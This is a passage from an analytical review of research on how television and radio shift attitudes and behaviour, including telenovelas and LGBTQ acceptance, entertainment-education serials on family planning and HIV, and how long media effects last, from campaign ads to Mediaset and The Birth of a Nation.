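Watching gay characters doesn't always improve viewers' attitudes. Gillig and Murphy (2016), in *Fostering Support for LGBTQ Youth*, recruited 469 people aged 13 to 21 and randomly chose some to watch a nine-and-a-half-minute compilation from the drama *The Fosters*. In it, two 13-year-old boys become friends, face bullying over nail polish and kiss. Straight participants who watched it had more negative attitudes to LGBTQ people and issues than those who did not (an average of 2.96 compared with 3.26 on a five-point scale). LGBTQ participants who watched it had more positive attitudes than those who did not (4.16 compared with 3.86). The overall effect was therefore close to zero.

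Straight viewers who felt more disgust had more negative attitudes, and boys felt more disgust than girls. But only the participants who watched the clips rated their emotions, so the disgust may partly reflect attitudes they already had. The scale also included statements such as "I feel restricted by the gender label(s) people attach to me". A straight boy could disagree with that more firmly after watching without becoming more hostile to anyone.

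The compilation condensed a long storyline into less than ten minutes, so viewers saw the kiss before they had much chance to get to know the boys. Many of these viewers would probably never have chosen the programme. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to how the show affects its regular audience, but a better guide to what happens when a gay character appears in a programme that everybody watches.

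### The backlash in Latin America

In *Telenovelas and Attitudes toward the LGBTIQ+ Community in Latin America*, Gulesci, Lombardi and Ramos (2023) listed 175 prime-time telenovelas with LGBTQ characters that aired between 2002 and 2019, and looked for ones that began during a national opinion survey. In Mexico, for example, interviews ran from 27 January to 26 February 2008, and *Alma de hierro*, which featured a gay couple, started on 18 February. Only people interviewed after it started could have seen the show or heard about it.

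The researchers compared people only within the same country and the same round of a survey, so the long rise in tolerance can't distort the result. The timing of thirteen launches allowed this comparison, eight for a question about gay people running for office and five for a question about whether homosexuality is justifiable. Both questions used a scale from 1 to 10.

| Answer | Average | Change after a new telenovela, in percentage points |
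|---|---|---|
| Approves of gay people running for office (6–10) | 38.5% | −3.6 |
| Strongly approves (10) | 14.7% | −3.6 |
| Strongly disapproves (1) | 29.1% | −1.3 (not significant) |
| Homosexuality is justifiable (6–10) | 27.2% | −4.0 |
| Homosexuality is never justifiable (1) | 39.0% | +6.8 |

People interviewed late in a survey may differ from those interviewed early in ways that affect their answers. In the first set of surveys, later respondents were about a year younger, which should have made them more tolerant. They were no less willing to let critics of the government run for office, so they don't seem to have been less tolerant in general. This is good evidence that something changed attitudes to gay people in particular.

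The size of the change is harder to believe. If a quarter of adults had seen the new show and nobody else reacted to it, approval among those viewers would have had to fall by about 14 points within a few weeks at most. A later summary, *Exposure to soap operas featuring LGBTQ+ characters has a negative short-term impact* (Lombardi and Ramos, 2024), points out that the estimate includes the effects of indirect exposure through conversation, social media and news coverage. People who never watched may have heard a priest or a politician complain about the programme. The true effect may also be smaller than the estimate. The surveys contain more than 200,000 interviews, but the result depends on only 13 launches, and other events in those weeks could have influenced the answers.

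Gulesci and colleagues suggest that comedies caused the backlash by presenting gay characters as caricatures. Approval of gay candidates fell by 7.8 points after a new comedy and by an insignificant 1.5 after a new drama. However, they had no scripts or recordings to analyse, and the comedy figure comes from only three shows. Dramas had the larger effect on whether people thought homosexuality could be justified, raising the share who answered "never" by 9.2 points, compared with an insignificant 2.7 for comedies. The explanation is therefore plausible, but their data support it only in part. The finding that approval rose after shows with bisexual characters is weaker still, because the result for gay candidates depends on a single Chilean telenovela.

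They also report a stronger backlash among conservative groups, but the gaps are tiny. Approval fell by 3.5 points among people who attended religious services at least monthly and by 3.3 points among everyone else. Finally, if a new show merely reminds people of a subject they disapprove of, approval should recover when the show ends. It did not, although the share who strongly disapproved fell by 2.7 points.

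These results don't refute the parasocial contact hypothesis, which is about characters viewers have come to know and like. A telenovela runs for about 160 episodes, and the surveys measured the public's reaction to only the first few. Opinion may have recovered or improved by the last episode, but the study can't show whether it did.

### How much of the rise in acceptance was television's doing?

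The share of American adults who called homosexual relations "always wrong" fell from about 77% in 1991 to just under 60% in early 1998, according to the General Social Survey. *Will & Grace* began that autumn. By the time it ended in 2006, the share was only two or three points lower, and the next large fall came afterwards. Gay characters had appeared on television before 1998, but this timing doesn't suggest that *Will & Grace*, the best-known programme, was a turning point.

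The size of the show's audience also limited its direct effect. Its 17.3 million weekly viewers were about 6% of Americans. Winning over one in ten of them would have moved national opinion by 0.6 points, or by about 2 points if three times as many people watched regularly at some point. Schiappa himself said in WGBH's *How TV Brought Gay People Into Our Homes* (2012) that such changes "are not huge", though he thought they could snowball.

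Other causes are more likely to explain a large share of the change. Older Americans were more disapproving, and younger ones gradually replaced them, but too slowly to explain all of the 1990s shift. People who had become adults since 1991 made up roughly an eighth of adults in 1998. Even if all of them had been accepting, replacement would account for only about 11 points of the nearly 20-point fall in disapproval, so many people must have changed their minds.

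Some people probably became more accepting of gay people because a friend or relative came out. A national study in 1993 found that knowing a gay person predicted attitudes to gay men better than education, age, religion or politics did. Self-selection affects this finding, since gay people are more likely to come out to those they expect to be kind. Approval also rose more in states with higher AIDS rates, according to research that Gulesci and colleagues cite, possibly because the epidemic made more gay people visible to their families. The same review cites evidence that attitudes improved after states and countries legally recognised same-sex couples. Legal recognition can't explain the change in the United States in the 1990s, because no state allowed same-sex marriage until 2004.

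Networks were partly responding to these changes. Bond and Compton cite the argument that networks added gay characters to attract young, socially liberal viewers, whom advertisers wanted to reach. The share of regular characters who were lesbian, gay, bisexual or transgender rose from 1.1% to 4.4% in the five years to 2012–13, when public opinion was already changing quickly.

Television probably contributed only a few points directly to a change of more than 30 points. A popular sitcom could have had a further effect by changing the perceived norm. Viewers knew that millions of other people were laughing along with a gay lawyer every week, and some may have concluded that open hostility to gay people was no longer respectable. The experiments and surveys of American viewers measured only personal beliefs, so they can't show whether this happened. Comparing heavier with lighter viewers would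 also miss any effect on the whole country, as with *16 and Pregnant*.

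## Can serial dramas be written to change norms on purpose?

Globo's novelas may have led Brazilian couples to have smaller families, but apparently nobody planned it. Other serials are entertainment-education, which is popular entertainment written to change specified knowledge, norms or behaviour. *Musekeweya*, the Rwandan reconciliation drama, is one example, and many others promote contraception or HIV prevention. Their producers often report large effects, mostly from comparisons that can't rule out other explanations. Two large randomised trials, which are more reliable, both found changes in health behaviour but much less evidence that norms had changed.

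### Sabido's method

The best-known method comes from Miguel Sabido, a Mexican theatre director who became a vice-president of the broadcaster Televisa. Between 1973 and 1998 he produced seven serials on social themes. Population Media Center, an American non-profit that makes radio and television serials around the world, credits its strategy to him.

The producers first study the intended audience and its culture. They then draw up a values grid, which lists the values the serial will promote and their opposites, and build the characters from it. Positive characters live by the promoted values, and the writers constantly reward them. Negative characters live by the opposites. According to slides by Ryerson, who founded Population Media Center, writers should slightly exaggerate the negative characters' bad behaviour, regularly punish it, and never let these characters change, though they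 may feel regret.

Transitional characters start out torn between the two sets of values, make mistakes, suffer the consequences and gradually adopt the promoted behaviour. Barker (2018), who teaches the method to scriptwriters, considers them the critical difference between these dramas and an ordinary telenovela, which needs only a hero and a villain.

*Apwe Plezi*, a radio serial on the Caribbean island of St Lucia, followed this pattern over 365 fifteen-minute episodes between 1996 and 1998. *Effects of an Entertainment-Education Radio Soap Opera on Family Planning and HIV* (Vaughan, Regis and St. Catherine, 2000) describes the characters. Leona wants to delay having children until she is financially secure. She leaves her boyfriend Marcus because she fears catching HIV from him, then marries him after he reforms. Tony refuses to support his children, rapes a woman on a date and contracts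 HIV. Georgie takes drugs and gets his 16-year-old girlfriend pregnant, then enters a rehabilitation programme.

Each episode ends with a cliffhanger and a brief epilogue, which asks the audience a question or gives practical information such as a telephone number. The St Lucian producers gave out a number for comments on the story. Some callers described being beaten or raped by their partners, so the island's Planned Parenthood association opened a counselling line, which took about 1,200 calls in less than a year.

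Sabido took the idea of role models from the psychologist Albert Bandura. According to The Communication Initiative's *Sabido Methodology*, Bandura's social learning theory holds that people learn new behaviour from other people's experiences as well as their own, so the audience must see what happens to each character. Bandura also emphasised self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can carry out a task, which grows when people watch someone like themselves succeed. This makes the wavering characters especially important. A woman who is afraid to mention contraception to her husband may learn more from a character who hesitates, tries and finds that her own husband listens than from a heroine who was never afraid.

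Population Media Center's *Theoretical Framework for Serial Dramas* (2008) adds four other theories, including Carl Jung's archetypes and the "triune brain", a three-layer model that neuroscientists have largely abandoned. In practice, the dramas rely mostly on Bandura's theory, which explains how one person learns from a character but not how a whole community comes to expect something different. A listener could learn from Leona how to refuse a man without changing her mind about what the neighbours think of women who do.

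### How the producers measure success

According to the United Nations Population Fund (UNFPA), Ryerson founded Population Media Center after seeing the results of a Tanzanian serial, *Twende na Wakati* (Let's Go with the Times). UNFPA supported that serial and later worked with his organisation. As evidence, Population Media Center and similar producers cite the size of their audiences, letters, and surveys in which listeners behave differently from non-listeners.

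The organisation received more than 15,000 letters about *Yeken Kignit*, an Ethiopian serial that began in 2002, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review (2008). The heroine's husband catches HIV, but she tests negative, nurses him until he dies, and marries again. The letters show that many people cared about her, but listeners who felt nothing had no reason to write. This kind of evidence is still common. Mediae (2026), the producer of a Kenyan television drama, reports about 4 million adult viewers on Saturday evenings and counts viewers who say they are considering changes as "signals of impact".

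Comparing listeners with non-listeners can mislead because people choose whether to listen. Suppose that half of a population of 1,000 approves of contraception before the first episode, and that 40% of those people tune in, compared with 20% of everyone else. The audience will then consist of 200 supporters and 100 others, so 67% of listeners approve, compared with 43% of the 700 non-listeners. A survey would show a gap of 24 percentage points even if the serial had changed no one's mind.

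In St Lucia, Vaughan and colleagues compared listeners with non-listeners, controlling for 13 characteristics such as religion, schooling and radio ownership, but not for people's earlier interest in the subject. They also compared surveys from before and after the serial began, which avoids self-selection but could pick up the effects of anything else that changed on the island. An attitude changed by the serial should ideally differ in both comparisons, although the change over time might be too small to detect because only 12% of adults listened every week. Of the nine attitudes they report, only one differed in both. The share of people who thought parents should impose their will on their children fell from 75% to 68%, and was lower among listeners (63%) than among non-listeners (71%).

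The other eight show a difference in only one comparison. Acceptance of husbands having other sexual partners fell from 27% to 14%, for example, but listeners and non-listeners did not differ significantly. Vaughan and colleagues still list this among the changes the serial most clearly influenced. That is hard to believe unless the serial's message spread widely through conversation, because 65% of people had never heard it.

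A better test of whether the serial reached people used "catapult", a slang word for condoms that its producers invented. Nobody could have known the word before the characters used it. In 1997, 22% of listeners knew it, and so did 13% of non-listeners, who must have learned it from listeners. So the serial did get people talking, but knowing the word doesn't show that they used condoms.

### Tanzania's *Twende na Wakati*

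The evaluation that impressed Ryerson had a comparison area. Seven Radio Tanzania stations broadcast *Twende na Wakati* from 1993. The Dodoma station carried other programmes until 1995, then broadcast the serial too. According to The Communication Initiative's *Effects of an Entertainment-Education Radio Soap Opera on Family Planning and HIV/AIDS*, a summary of the 1999 evaluation, Everett Rogers and his colleagues surveyed about 2,750 households every year. GiveWell (2012), an American charity evaluator, reproduces their family planning results. The changes below are in percentage points, except for the number of children.

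| Outcome | Areas with the serial, 1993–95 | Dodoma without it, 1993–95 | Dodoma with it, 1995–97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes people can determine their family size | +11 | +6 | +19 |
| Ideal number of children | −0.3 | −0.4 | −0.18 |
| Approves of family planning | +3 | −6 | +5 |
| Married women using family planning | +10 | −11 | +16 |
| Married women currently pregnant | −3 | +1 | −7 |

Difference-in-differences gives an effect of 21 points on contraceptive use between 1993 and 1995. More than half of that is an unexplained 11-point fall in Dodoma. An unusually low reading in the 1995 survey would explain both the fall and Dodoma's recovery after 1995, which otherwise looks like a second success for the serial. Another report by the same research team, summarised in The Communication Initiative's *Impact Data*, shows use rising from 25% to 33% in the areas with the serial and falling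 from 51% to 46% in Dodoma. Those figures give an effect of 13 points.

The clinic records are better evidence because they don't depend on the surveys. Before the serial, the average number of people adopting contraception at each clinic was growing by 0.7 a month in the areas that got it first and by 0.5 in Dodoma. While only the first areas had the serial, growth rose to 1.6 a month there and stayed at 0.6 in Dodoma. When Dodoma got the serial, its growth rose to 1.2, and the numbers elsewhere levelled off. For some other factor to explain both increases, it would have to appear in the first areas in 1993 and in Dodoma two years later.

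GiveWell still judged the evidence weak, because the two areas differed in many ways and services were changing. Between 1993 and 1997, the share of people with family planning services in their own village rose from 45% to 78% in the first areas and from 73% to 87% in Dodoma. Two other radio programmes on health also aired in both areas. Rogers and his colleagues had only one comparison area, so anything peculiar to Dodoma in those years would affect the result, however many households they interviewed.

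The serial did not reduce the number of children people considered ideal, since that number fell slightly more in Dodoma, where the local station did not carry it. Rogers and his colleagues thought the serial worked mainly by getting couples to talk. Of the married women who listened and discussed it with their husbands, 64% adopted family planning, compared with 19% of others. But a couple already thinking about contraception has more reason to discuss a story about it. Even in Dodoma, where contraceptive use was falling, listeners were much more likely than non-listeners to use contraception. People who heard the serial there had probably travelled, lived near another transmitter or looked for it, so they were not typical of the area.

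### MTV Shuga in Nigeria

Banerjee, La Ferrara and Orozco-Olvera (2019), in *The Entertaining Way to Behavioral Change*, avoided these problems by choosing the audience themselves. They invited more than 5,000 young adults in south-west Nigeria to free screenings in 80 places. In 54 of them, chosen at random, the audience saw *MTV Shuga*, a television drama about young people and HIV. In the other 26, it saw a drama that did not mention HIV. According to Bocconi University (*MTV Shuga*), the audience watched eight 20-minute episodes in two sittings.

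Eight months later, *Shuga*'s viewers knew more about HIV and were more accepting of people who had it. Banerjee and colleagues gave participants vouchers for an HIV test and counted how many they used, rather than relying on what people said. The screenings raised testing by 3.1 percentage points, which doubled the rate. Chlamydia was 55% less common among women who had seen *Shuga*, while the fall among men was not statistically significant. Viewers were no more likely to use condoms, but they reported fewer overlapping relationships, which may explain the fall in infections. These are good results in a field where, according to a review that Banerjee and colleagues cite, only one in seven attempts to prevent sexual transmission of HIV had worked.

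They also tested whether *Shuga* worked by changing norms. In simplified form, their model of a person's choice is

choice = α × (what seems right) + β × (what others are expected to choose) + (1 − α − β) × (own preference)

where α and β measure how much weight a person gives to being right and to conforming. If β is 0.5, someone who learns that others are one unit more liberal than she thought will move half a unit. If β is zero, the news makes no difference to her.

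In a randomly chosen half of the *Shuga* locations, the researchers therefore also showed the audience how other young people had answered questions about HIV after watching. People who had underestimated how liberal others were should have changed most, but they didn't. Adding the statistics also didn't change the average viewer any more than *Shuga* did alone. The researchers let some viewers bring up to two friends, in case people needed to know what their friends thought before changing their own opinions, but this had no additional effect on attitudes or behaviour.

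*Shuga* therefore seems to have worked mostly by getting individuals to take in information they would otherwise have ignored. The effects were stronger among viewers who were more immersed in the story, although those viewers may also have been more receptive in other ways. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that norms count for little in decisions as private as an HIV test. We can't tell from the Nigerian trial how a drama would affect a more public decision, like the one in the Saudi experiment about whether a wife works outside the home. We also can't tell who would have watched *Shuga* without an invitation.

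### A radio with and without the message

Serials like these reach people through a radio or television that also carries other programs. In rural Burkina Faso, Glennerster, Murray and Pouliquen (2026), in *Mass Media and Contraception Use*, separated the effect of a family planning campaign from the effect of having a radio. They randomly chose 8 of 16 local radio stations to broadcast the campaign for two and a half years. In areas with and without the campaign, they also gave radios to randomly chosen women whose households had none.

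Development Media International, a non-governmental organisation that employs Murray (she did not handle the data), ran the campaign. Stations played ten 90-second spots a day, many of them short stories about a moment of decision, and three one-hour phone-in programmes a week, rather than a Sabido serial.

| Comparison | Change in use of modern contraception, in percentage points | p-value |
|---|---|---|
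| Given a radio or not, without the campaign | −4.6 | 0.042 |
| Given a radio or not, with the campaign | +5.3 | 0.026 |
| All women in campaign areas and all women elsewhere | +5.1 | 0.011 |

Getting a radio without the campaign made women less likely to use contraception, so the campaign's own effect on women who were given radios was the gap between the first two rows, 9.9 points. The third row shows the increase in the wider population, from 29.5%. That increase implies a persuasion rate of 8.1%, close to that of the Russian channel NTV. Clinic records also show more women getting contraceptives. The share of women who had given birth in the past year was 1.5 points lower in campaign areas, though this difference was not quite statistically significant. A five-point increase is probably a better guide than the Tanzanian survey to what a heavy, well-run campaign can achieve.

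The campaign worked by correcting false beliefs. The share of women who thought modern contraception causes sterility fell from 26% to 17%. Women did not want fewer children than before, and their attitudes to gender did not change. Women who had no radio and weren't given one were just as likely to use contraception in campaign areas as elsewhere, so the campaign's effect seems to have spread little from listeners to their neighbours. A change in the norms of whole villages would probably have affected those women too.

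The result for access alone is more surprising, because ordinary programming already included some advice on family planning, and modernisation theory predicts that radio will weaken local custom by showing people other ways of life. Glennerster and colleagues note that phone-in and debate programmes took up 17% of peak listening time on stations without the campaign. Station managers said that callers to these programmes condemned contraception and that hosts felt unprepared to contradict them. A woman who had wanted to stop having children may have heard that her community disapproved and given up on the idea. Contraceptive use fell most, by 8.7 percentage points, among women who before the trial had not wanted to become pregnant but were not using contraception. Their desired number of children did not change.

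This is a plausible example of radio changing behaviour through perceived norms, but Glennerster and colleagues offer it as a conjecture. The fall in contraceptive use is also only just significant, with a confidence interval of about 0.2 to 9 points. Women given a radio without the campaign expressed more conservative views on gender. For example, they were 3.6 points more likely to agree that a man is superior to a woman. But this effect does not survive a correction for the number of outcomes tested, so it is better to treat it as unproven. *The media or the message?*, an earlier version of the study, reported the effect in its abstract, and the 2026 abstract still says that access reinforced traditional gender norms.

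Glennerster and colleagues suggest that mass media pull people towards the norms of the audience they join. In Brazil and India, rural women joined a national audience with smaller families, while in Burkina Faso they joined a local one in which most women did not use contraception. Cheung's 2012 study of educational radio drama, women's status and schooling in Cambodia fits with the first two cases in their account, because listeners heard more progressive content than they were used to. If they are right, the effect of getting a radio on norms depends on whose views listeners hear.

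### When listeners like the villain

Sabido's method depends on the audience judging characters as the writers intend. In St Lucia, 17% of all listeners thought the character Tony was morally good and 12% thought he was morally bad. Among regular listeners, 38% thought he was good. Researchers call it the Archie Bunker effect when audiences admire a character meant as a bad example, after the bigot in an American sitcom.

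Vaughan and colleagues learned about the problem early from focus groups. The scriptwriter made Tony and another villain, Chester, behave worse, then gave Tony HIV and had another character stab Chester to death in prison, but listeners thought no less of them. After an episode in which Chester committed rape, a 27-year-old man said, "I don't understand how they arrested the man for demanding sex from his woman." Punishing a character teaches a lesson only to people who already think he did something wrong, and the listeners the writers most wanted to reach were the least likely to think so.

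Other failures have more ordinary causes. *Apwe Plezi* competed with a popular new music station and, for part of each year, with the American soap opera *The Young and the Restless*, which aired at the same time. About 16% of women listened regularly, and 53% of women with partners already used contraception. Vaughan and colleagues therefore calculated that use could have risen by at most eight points, even if every regular listener who wasn't using contraception had started. Based on listeners' own reports, they expected a rise of about two points. Their surveys found a rise of one point but were too small to distinguish it from zero.

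Listeners also need services they can turn to for help. Glennerster and colleagues surveyed women only in villages within five kilometres of a health centre, and very few clinics had run out of contraceptives, so their results may not apply where supplies are poor. A woman who called the St Lucian comment line said her partner had been beating her for about ten months. She had gone to the police, who said they would come but never did.

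### Who chooses the values?

Foreign organisations pay for many of these programmes, which raises the question of whose values they promote. Population Media Center's *Annual Report 2004* (2004) describes the organisation's work as teaching people the benefits of small families, encouraging contraception and promoting gender equity, partly to reduce humanity's impact on the environment. UNFPA helped fund *Twende na Wakati*, and the Gates Foundation and the World Bank paid for the *Shuga* trial.

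Ryerson answers that national policymakers set the agenda, so each serial covers only issues the country has officially approved. That was broadly true in Tanzania, where the government had adopted a policy in 1992 to slow population growth and two ministries were partners in the serial. But governments can want smaller families than their citizens do. In rural Burkina Faso, the average woman wanted 5.9 children in 2010, not many fewer than the 6.7 she could expect to have.

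Glennerster and colleagues have a better defence because their campaign did not change what people wanted. It helped women who already wanted to avoid pregnancy, mostly by correcting false beliefs about side effects. Women in campaign areas also rated their own health and well-being higher. This defence doesn't apply to a serial that tries to change what people think husbands, wives and parents owe one another, as *Apwe Plezi* did.

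The matter isn't fully settled in Burkina Faso either. The campaign took airtime mainly from debates and phone-ins, which fell from 19% to 11% of peak listening time. On those programmes, local people could say what they thought, including that contraception was wrong. Glennerster and colleagues think the new information mattered more than the loss of the old programmes, but they can't rule out that both contributed. Women were better off for learning that the pill wouldn't make them sterile, but their neighbours had less opportunity to disagree on air.

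At least some listeners know that the producers are trying to send messages. A 37-year-old woman in St Lucia told a focus group that she liked how the makers of *Apwe Plezi* used the story to do this, and complained only that the character Tony should suffer more.

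## How long do changes caused by media last?

Researchers usually measure a broadcast's effect while it is still on the air or soon after it ends. Globo broadcast throughout the years the Brazilian study covers, so nobody knows whether births would have risen again if the novelas had stopped. *How Quickly We Forget* (Hill, Lo and colleagues, 2013) similarly notes that the original Fox News study could not show how long the channel's influence would last if it went off the air. A few researchers have followed people after their exposure ended, or compared places decades later, and found effects of very different lengths. One advertising campaign's effect on voters disappeared within a week, while a film first shown in 1915 seems to have influenced where American hate groups operate today.

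### Two measurements and a comparison group

Persistence is the share of an initial effect that remains after exposure ends, and decay is the share that is lost. To measure persistence, researchers need to record the effect when exposure ends and again later, with a comparison group that stays unexposed throughout. Such groups are hard to keep. In Tanzania, for example, Dodoma was the comparison area for *Twende na Wakati*, but its station began carrying the program after two years. From then on, the gap between Dodoma and the other areas could close because Dodoma was catching up, even if the effect elsewhere had not decayed.

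Small samples also make it hard to measure how long effects last. Suppose a serial raises support for smaller families by 4 points, and a year later the difference is 2 points with a standard error of 1. The best guess is that half the effect has persisted, but the later difference could plausibly be anything from 0 to 4 points, so the effect may have vanished or not faded at all. A survey big enough to detect an effect is often far too small to show how much of it is left, and follow-ups of chatbot experiments have the same problem.

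### Half-lives

The simplest model of decay assumes that an effect loses the same proportion of its size every day. Its half-life is the time it takes to shrink by half, and after t days the remaining effect is

E(t) = E(0) × (1/2)^(t/h)

where E(0) is the initial effect and h is the half-life in days. If an advertisement moves opinion by 8 points and the half-life is four days, 4 points remain after four days, 2 after eight and 1 after twelve. After six weeks less than a hundredth of a point is left.

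Hill and colleagues estimated that the effects of television advertisements in the 2000 presidential election had a half-life of about four days. They used about 12,000 interviews from the last two months of the campaign and matched each one with the advertisements shown in that person's media market up to that day. Their estimate depends heavily on the shape of the curve they fitted to the data, with one curve giving a half-life of 2 days and another giving 11.

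The best-fitting curves fell steeply at first and then flattened out. Depending on the curve, 5 to 10% of an advertisement's effect remained after six weeks. If the half-life had stayed at four days, less than 0.1% would have remained. Hill and colleagues attribute this pattern to differences in how people form opinions. Most people judge a candidate from whatever comes to mind when the interviewer calls, and they soon forget the advertisement. A minority think about each message as they receive it and store the resulting opinion, which can outlast their memory of the message. In the 2006 races for governor and Congress, the half-life was only one or two days and the study found no lasting effect, though few of those candidates advertised early enough for one to be detected.

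A steady supply of messages can make a short-lived effect look permanent. If a daily broadcast adds 1 point to an effect with a half-life of four days, about 16% of the total disappears each day. The total climbs to about 6 points and stays there, because each day's loss equals each day's gain. A researcher would measure the same 6 points after one year and after ten, yet half of them would vanish within four days of the last broadcast. Globo's roughly constant effect on births could also be a short-lived effect sustained by continued broadcasts.

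### Texas voters and Fox News viewers

The cleanest evidence of fast decay comes from the Texas experiment mentioned earlier, in which Governor Rick Perry's 2006 campaign randomized when its advertisements started in each media market and how many television advertisements ran. For *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (2011), Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues had interviewers telephone about 1,000 registered voters a day and call back a month after the television campaign ended.

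According to J-PAL's *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, Perry's standing was 4.73 points higher in the weeks when the advertisements ran. In the following week, the effect was −0.17 points, effectively zero. The main advertisement showed sweeping landscapes and ended "I'm proud of Texas. How 'bout you?", so it gave viewers little to think about afterwards. Gerber and colleagues concluded that the advertising had briefly brought favourable thoughts to mind without changing the opinions voters kept in memory.

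The effects of some other messages have lasted longer, so a half-life of a few days is not a general rule. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, found that reading a single opinion article shifted people's views on its subject by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and that the shift lasted at least a month. Their participants read a whole argument, which takes more effort than watching an advertisement with partial attention. *Testing Overall and Synergistic Campaign Effects in a Partisan Statewide Election*, a field experiment in the 2014 Texas governor's race, also found some durable effects on attitudes to the candidate.

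After finding that campaign contact persuades almost nobody, Broockman and Kalla tested the effect of much longer media exposure. For *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes* (2025), they paid regular Fox News viewers to watch CNN in 2020. The roughly 800 participants watched about 14 hours of Fox News a week, and 92% called themselves Republicans (CJR 2022). More than 300 of them received $15 an hour to watch CNN instead, took regular quizzes on its content, and averaged nearly six hours a week. The arrangement lasted 30 days (Picot, *Priority Theme Spotlight*), so each person watched about 25 hours of CNN on average.

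The CNN viewers learned things that Fox News had covered less, and some of their attitudes became more moderate. When the payments stopped, most of them went back to Fox News, and the changes largely receded. The Texas voters simply stopped seeing an advertisement, whereas the former CNN viewers returned to many hours a week of the opposing account. Broockman and Kalla's experiment therefore can't show whether they forgot what they had learned or Fox News persuaded them back.

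### Italian towns with early entertainment television

*The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2019; details here are from the 2018 manuscript) studies Mediaset, the commercial network that Silvio Berlusconi assembled from local stations in the early 1980s. Mediaset devoted about 90% of its airtime to light entertainment and films and had no newscasts until 1991. A good signal reached about half of all Italians in 1985 and 98% by the end of 1990. Berlusconi did not enter politics until the winter of 1993–94, so he probably did not place transmitters to win votes.

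Durante and colleagues compared towns in the same electoral district and local labour market whose 1985 signal differed because of hills. They estimate that by 1990, towns reached early had received Mediaset for about seven years and towns reached late for about four. The table shows how a signal one standard deviation stronger affected the vote for Berlusconi's party, Forza Italia.

| Election | Change in Forza Italia's vote, in percentage points | Standard error |
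|---|---|---|
| 1994 | +0.85 | 0.23 |
| 1996 | +0.71 | 0.20 |
| 2001 | +0.83 | 0.30 |
| 2006 | +0.95 | 0.28 |
| 2008 | +1.02 | 0.34 |
| 2013 | +0.20 | 0.27 |

The effect had not shrunk 18 years after nearly every town had the same channels. But a lasting, unrecorded difference between the towns would produce the same steady gap. Towns with a stronger signal were still slightly richer and better educated after the adjustment for terrain, and Durante and colleagues controlled for income and education. Signal strength was also unrelated to how the towns had voted in five national elections between 1976 and 1992, which is more reassuring evidence against such a difference.

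Surveys of individual voters suggest that the steady overall effect combines separate effects on the young and the old. Early exposure raised the probability of voting for Forza Italia by 7.8 percentage points among people who were under 10 in 1985 and by 9.8 points among those aged 55 or over. The surveys show no significant effect on people in between. These estimates are probably too large, because they rest on comparisons across whole provinces and imply an average effect about three times the one in the election results.

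The older viewers grew attached to Mediaset. Once it had newscasts, which favoured Berlusconi, these viewers were about 17 points more likely to get their news mainly from Mediaset channels, so their exposure never ended. The children scored lower on numeracy and literacy tests as adults and took less interest in politics, and Forza Italia was more popular with less educated voters. Hardly any of these children could vote in 1994, but by 2008 they were adults, and the youngest of the older group were 78. The effect on a town can therefore stay stable while the people responsible for it change.

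In 2013 the effect of early access to Mediaset on Forza Italia's vote disappeared, but the new Five Star Movement's vote share was about half a percentage point higher in towns that got Mediaset early. Durante and colleagues take this as a sign that entertainment television made people receptive to populists in general. The Five Star estimate is only just statistically significant, so this interpretation is less secure than the results for Forza Italia.

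### The Birth of a Nation and the Ku Klux Klan

D. W. Griffith's silent film *The Birth of a Nation* (1915) portrayed the original Ku Klux Klan as heroes and Black Americans as predators. It needed an orchestra and special equipment, so touring companies took it from town to town for nearly five years and reached 621 counties. Ang (2023) used this slow tour to estimate the film's effects. The chance of a lynching in a county rose about fourfold in the month after the film arrived. This estimate is imprecise because only 15 of the counties had a lynching or a race riot in the following year.

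The touring companies preferred large, urban counties, so to estimate the film's longer-run effect, Ang predicted which counties got it from whether they already had a theatre in 1914. Screening the film raised a county's chance of having a chapter of the revived Klan by 1930 by more than 60 percentage points. As a rough calculation, if that applied to all 621 counties that screened it, the film would account for about 370 of the 972 counties with a chapter, which is a lot to attribute to one film.

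Klan recruiters in the 1920s may have gone to the same busy towns that had built theatres, which could explain the link between theatres and Klan chapters. Ang checks this in two ways. In Kansas, where the governor had banned the film, counties with theatres were no more likely to get Klan chapters than counties without them, but a single state is a weak test. Theatres built after the tour ended also did not predict Klan chapters. This is better evidence, although towns that built theatres late may have differed from those that built them early.

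The same counties had more hate crimes, and more hate groups between 2000 and 2019. Ang finds that the revived Klan accounts for almost all of this long-run effect. The film helped to revive the Klan, which from June 1920 had a department for recruiting members. Without an organisation, few people are likely to have kept an opinion from 1916 and passed it down. David Duke, a later Klan leader, also showed the film to new initiates, so it continued to reach some members.

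### East Germans and Western advertising

Before German reunification in 1990, most East Germans could watch West German television, but those in a few areas, such as around Dresden, could not. Bursztyn and Cantoni (2016) compared what the two groups bought after reunification. Those who had received Western channels did not spend more overall, but they spent more on the kinds of goods that Western television had advertised heavily. This difference had disappeared by 1998.

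Former viewers and people who had no reception differed for several years and then converged, and the cause of the convergence is unclear. Former viewers may have lost their taste for the advertised goods, or everyone else may have caught up, since Western advertising now reached the whole country. The areas without reception could also have differed in other ways, such as incomes or the shops that opened there, although geography rather than personal choice determined who could watch.

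### Why some effects last

All the evidence for effects lasting decades comes from natural experiments, where researchers can mistake a permanent difference between places for a permanent effect of a broadcast. Researchers who look for a film's influence a century later are also less likely to publish if they find nothing. Even so, the contrast with the Texas result is too large to dismiss, and it has several possible explanations.

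Age at exposure is a plausible explanation for why some effects last longer than others. The Italian children had presumably failed to develop certain skills, which are hard to make up at 40. But only the Italian study separates people by age at exposure, and it finds an equally large effect among people over 55.

Effects did not always last longer in the studies with longer exposure. Twenty-five hours of CNN had little lasting effect, while viewers in the Nigerian trial of *MTV Shuga* watched for less than three hours and still differed from the comparison group eight months later. But none of these studies randomly varied how long people were exposed, so longer exposure to the same programme could still make its effects last longer.

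A temporary change of mind can have permanent results if it comes just before an act that is hard to undo. Hill and colleagues found that, per viewing, advertisements shown on the day before the 2000 election had about 28 times as much effect on votes as those shown in the previous six weeks. Opinions that would have faded within days still counted on election day. The same is true of births. Suppose Globo lowered a woman's chance of giving birth by half a percentage point a year, but only in the years she watched. If the network had closed after ten years, birth rates would have recovered at once, but women would have had 0.05 fewer children each on average, unless they made up for the missing births later. Divorce is partly reversible, since people can remarry. Irreversible acts can't explain the Italian results, because voters make a new choice at every election.

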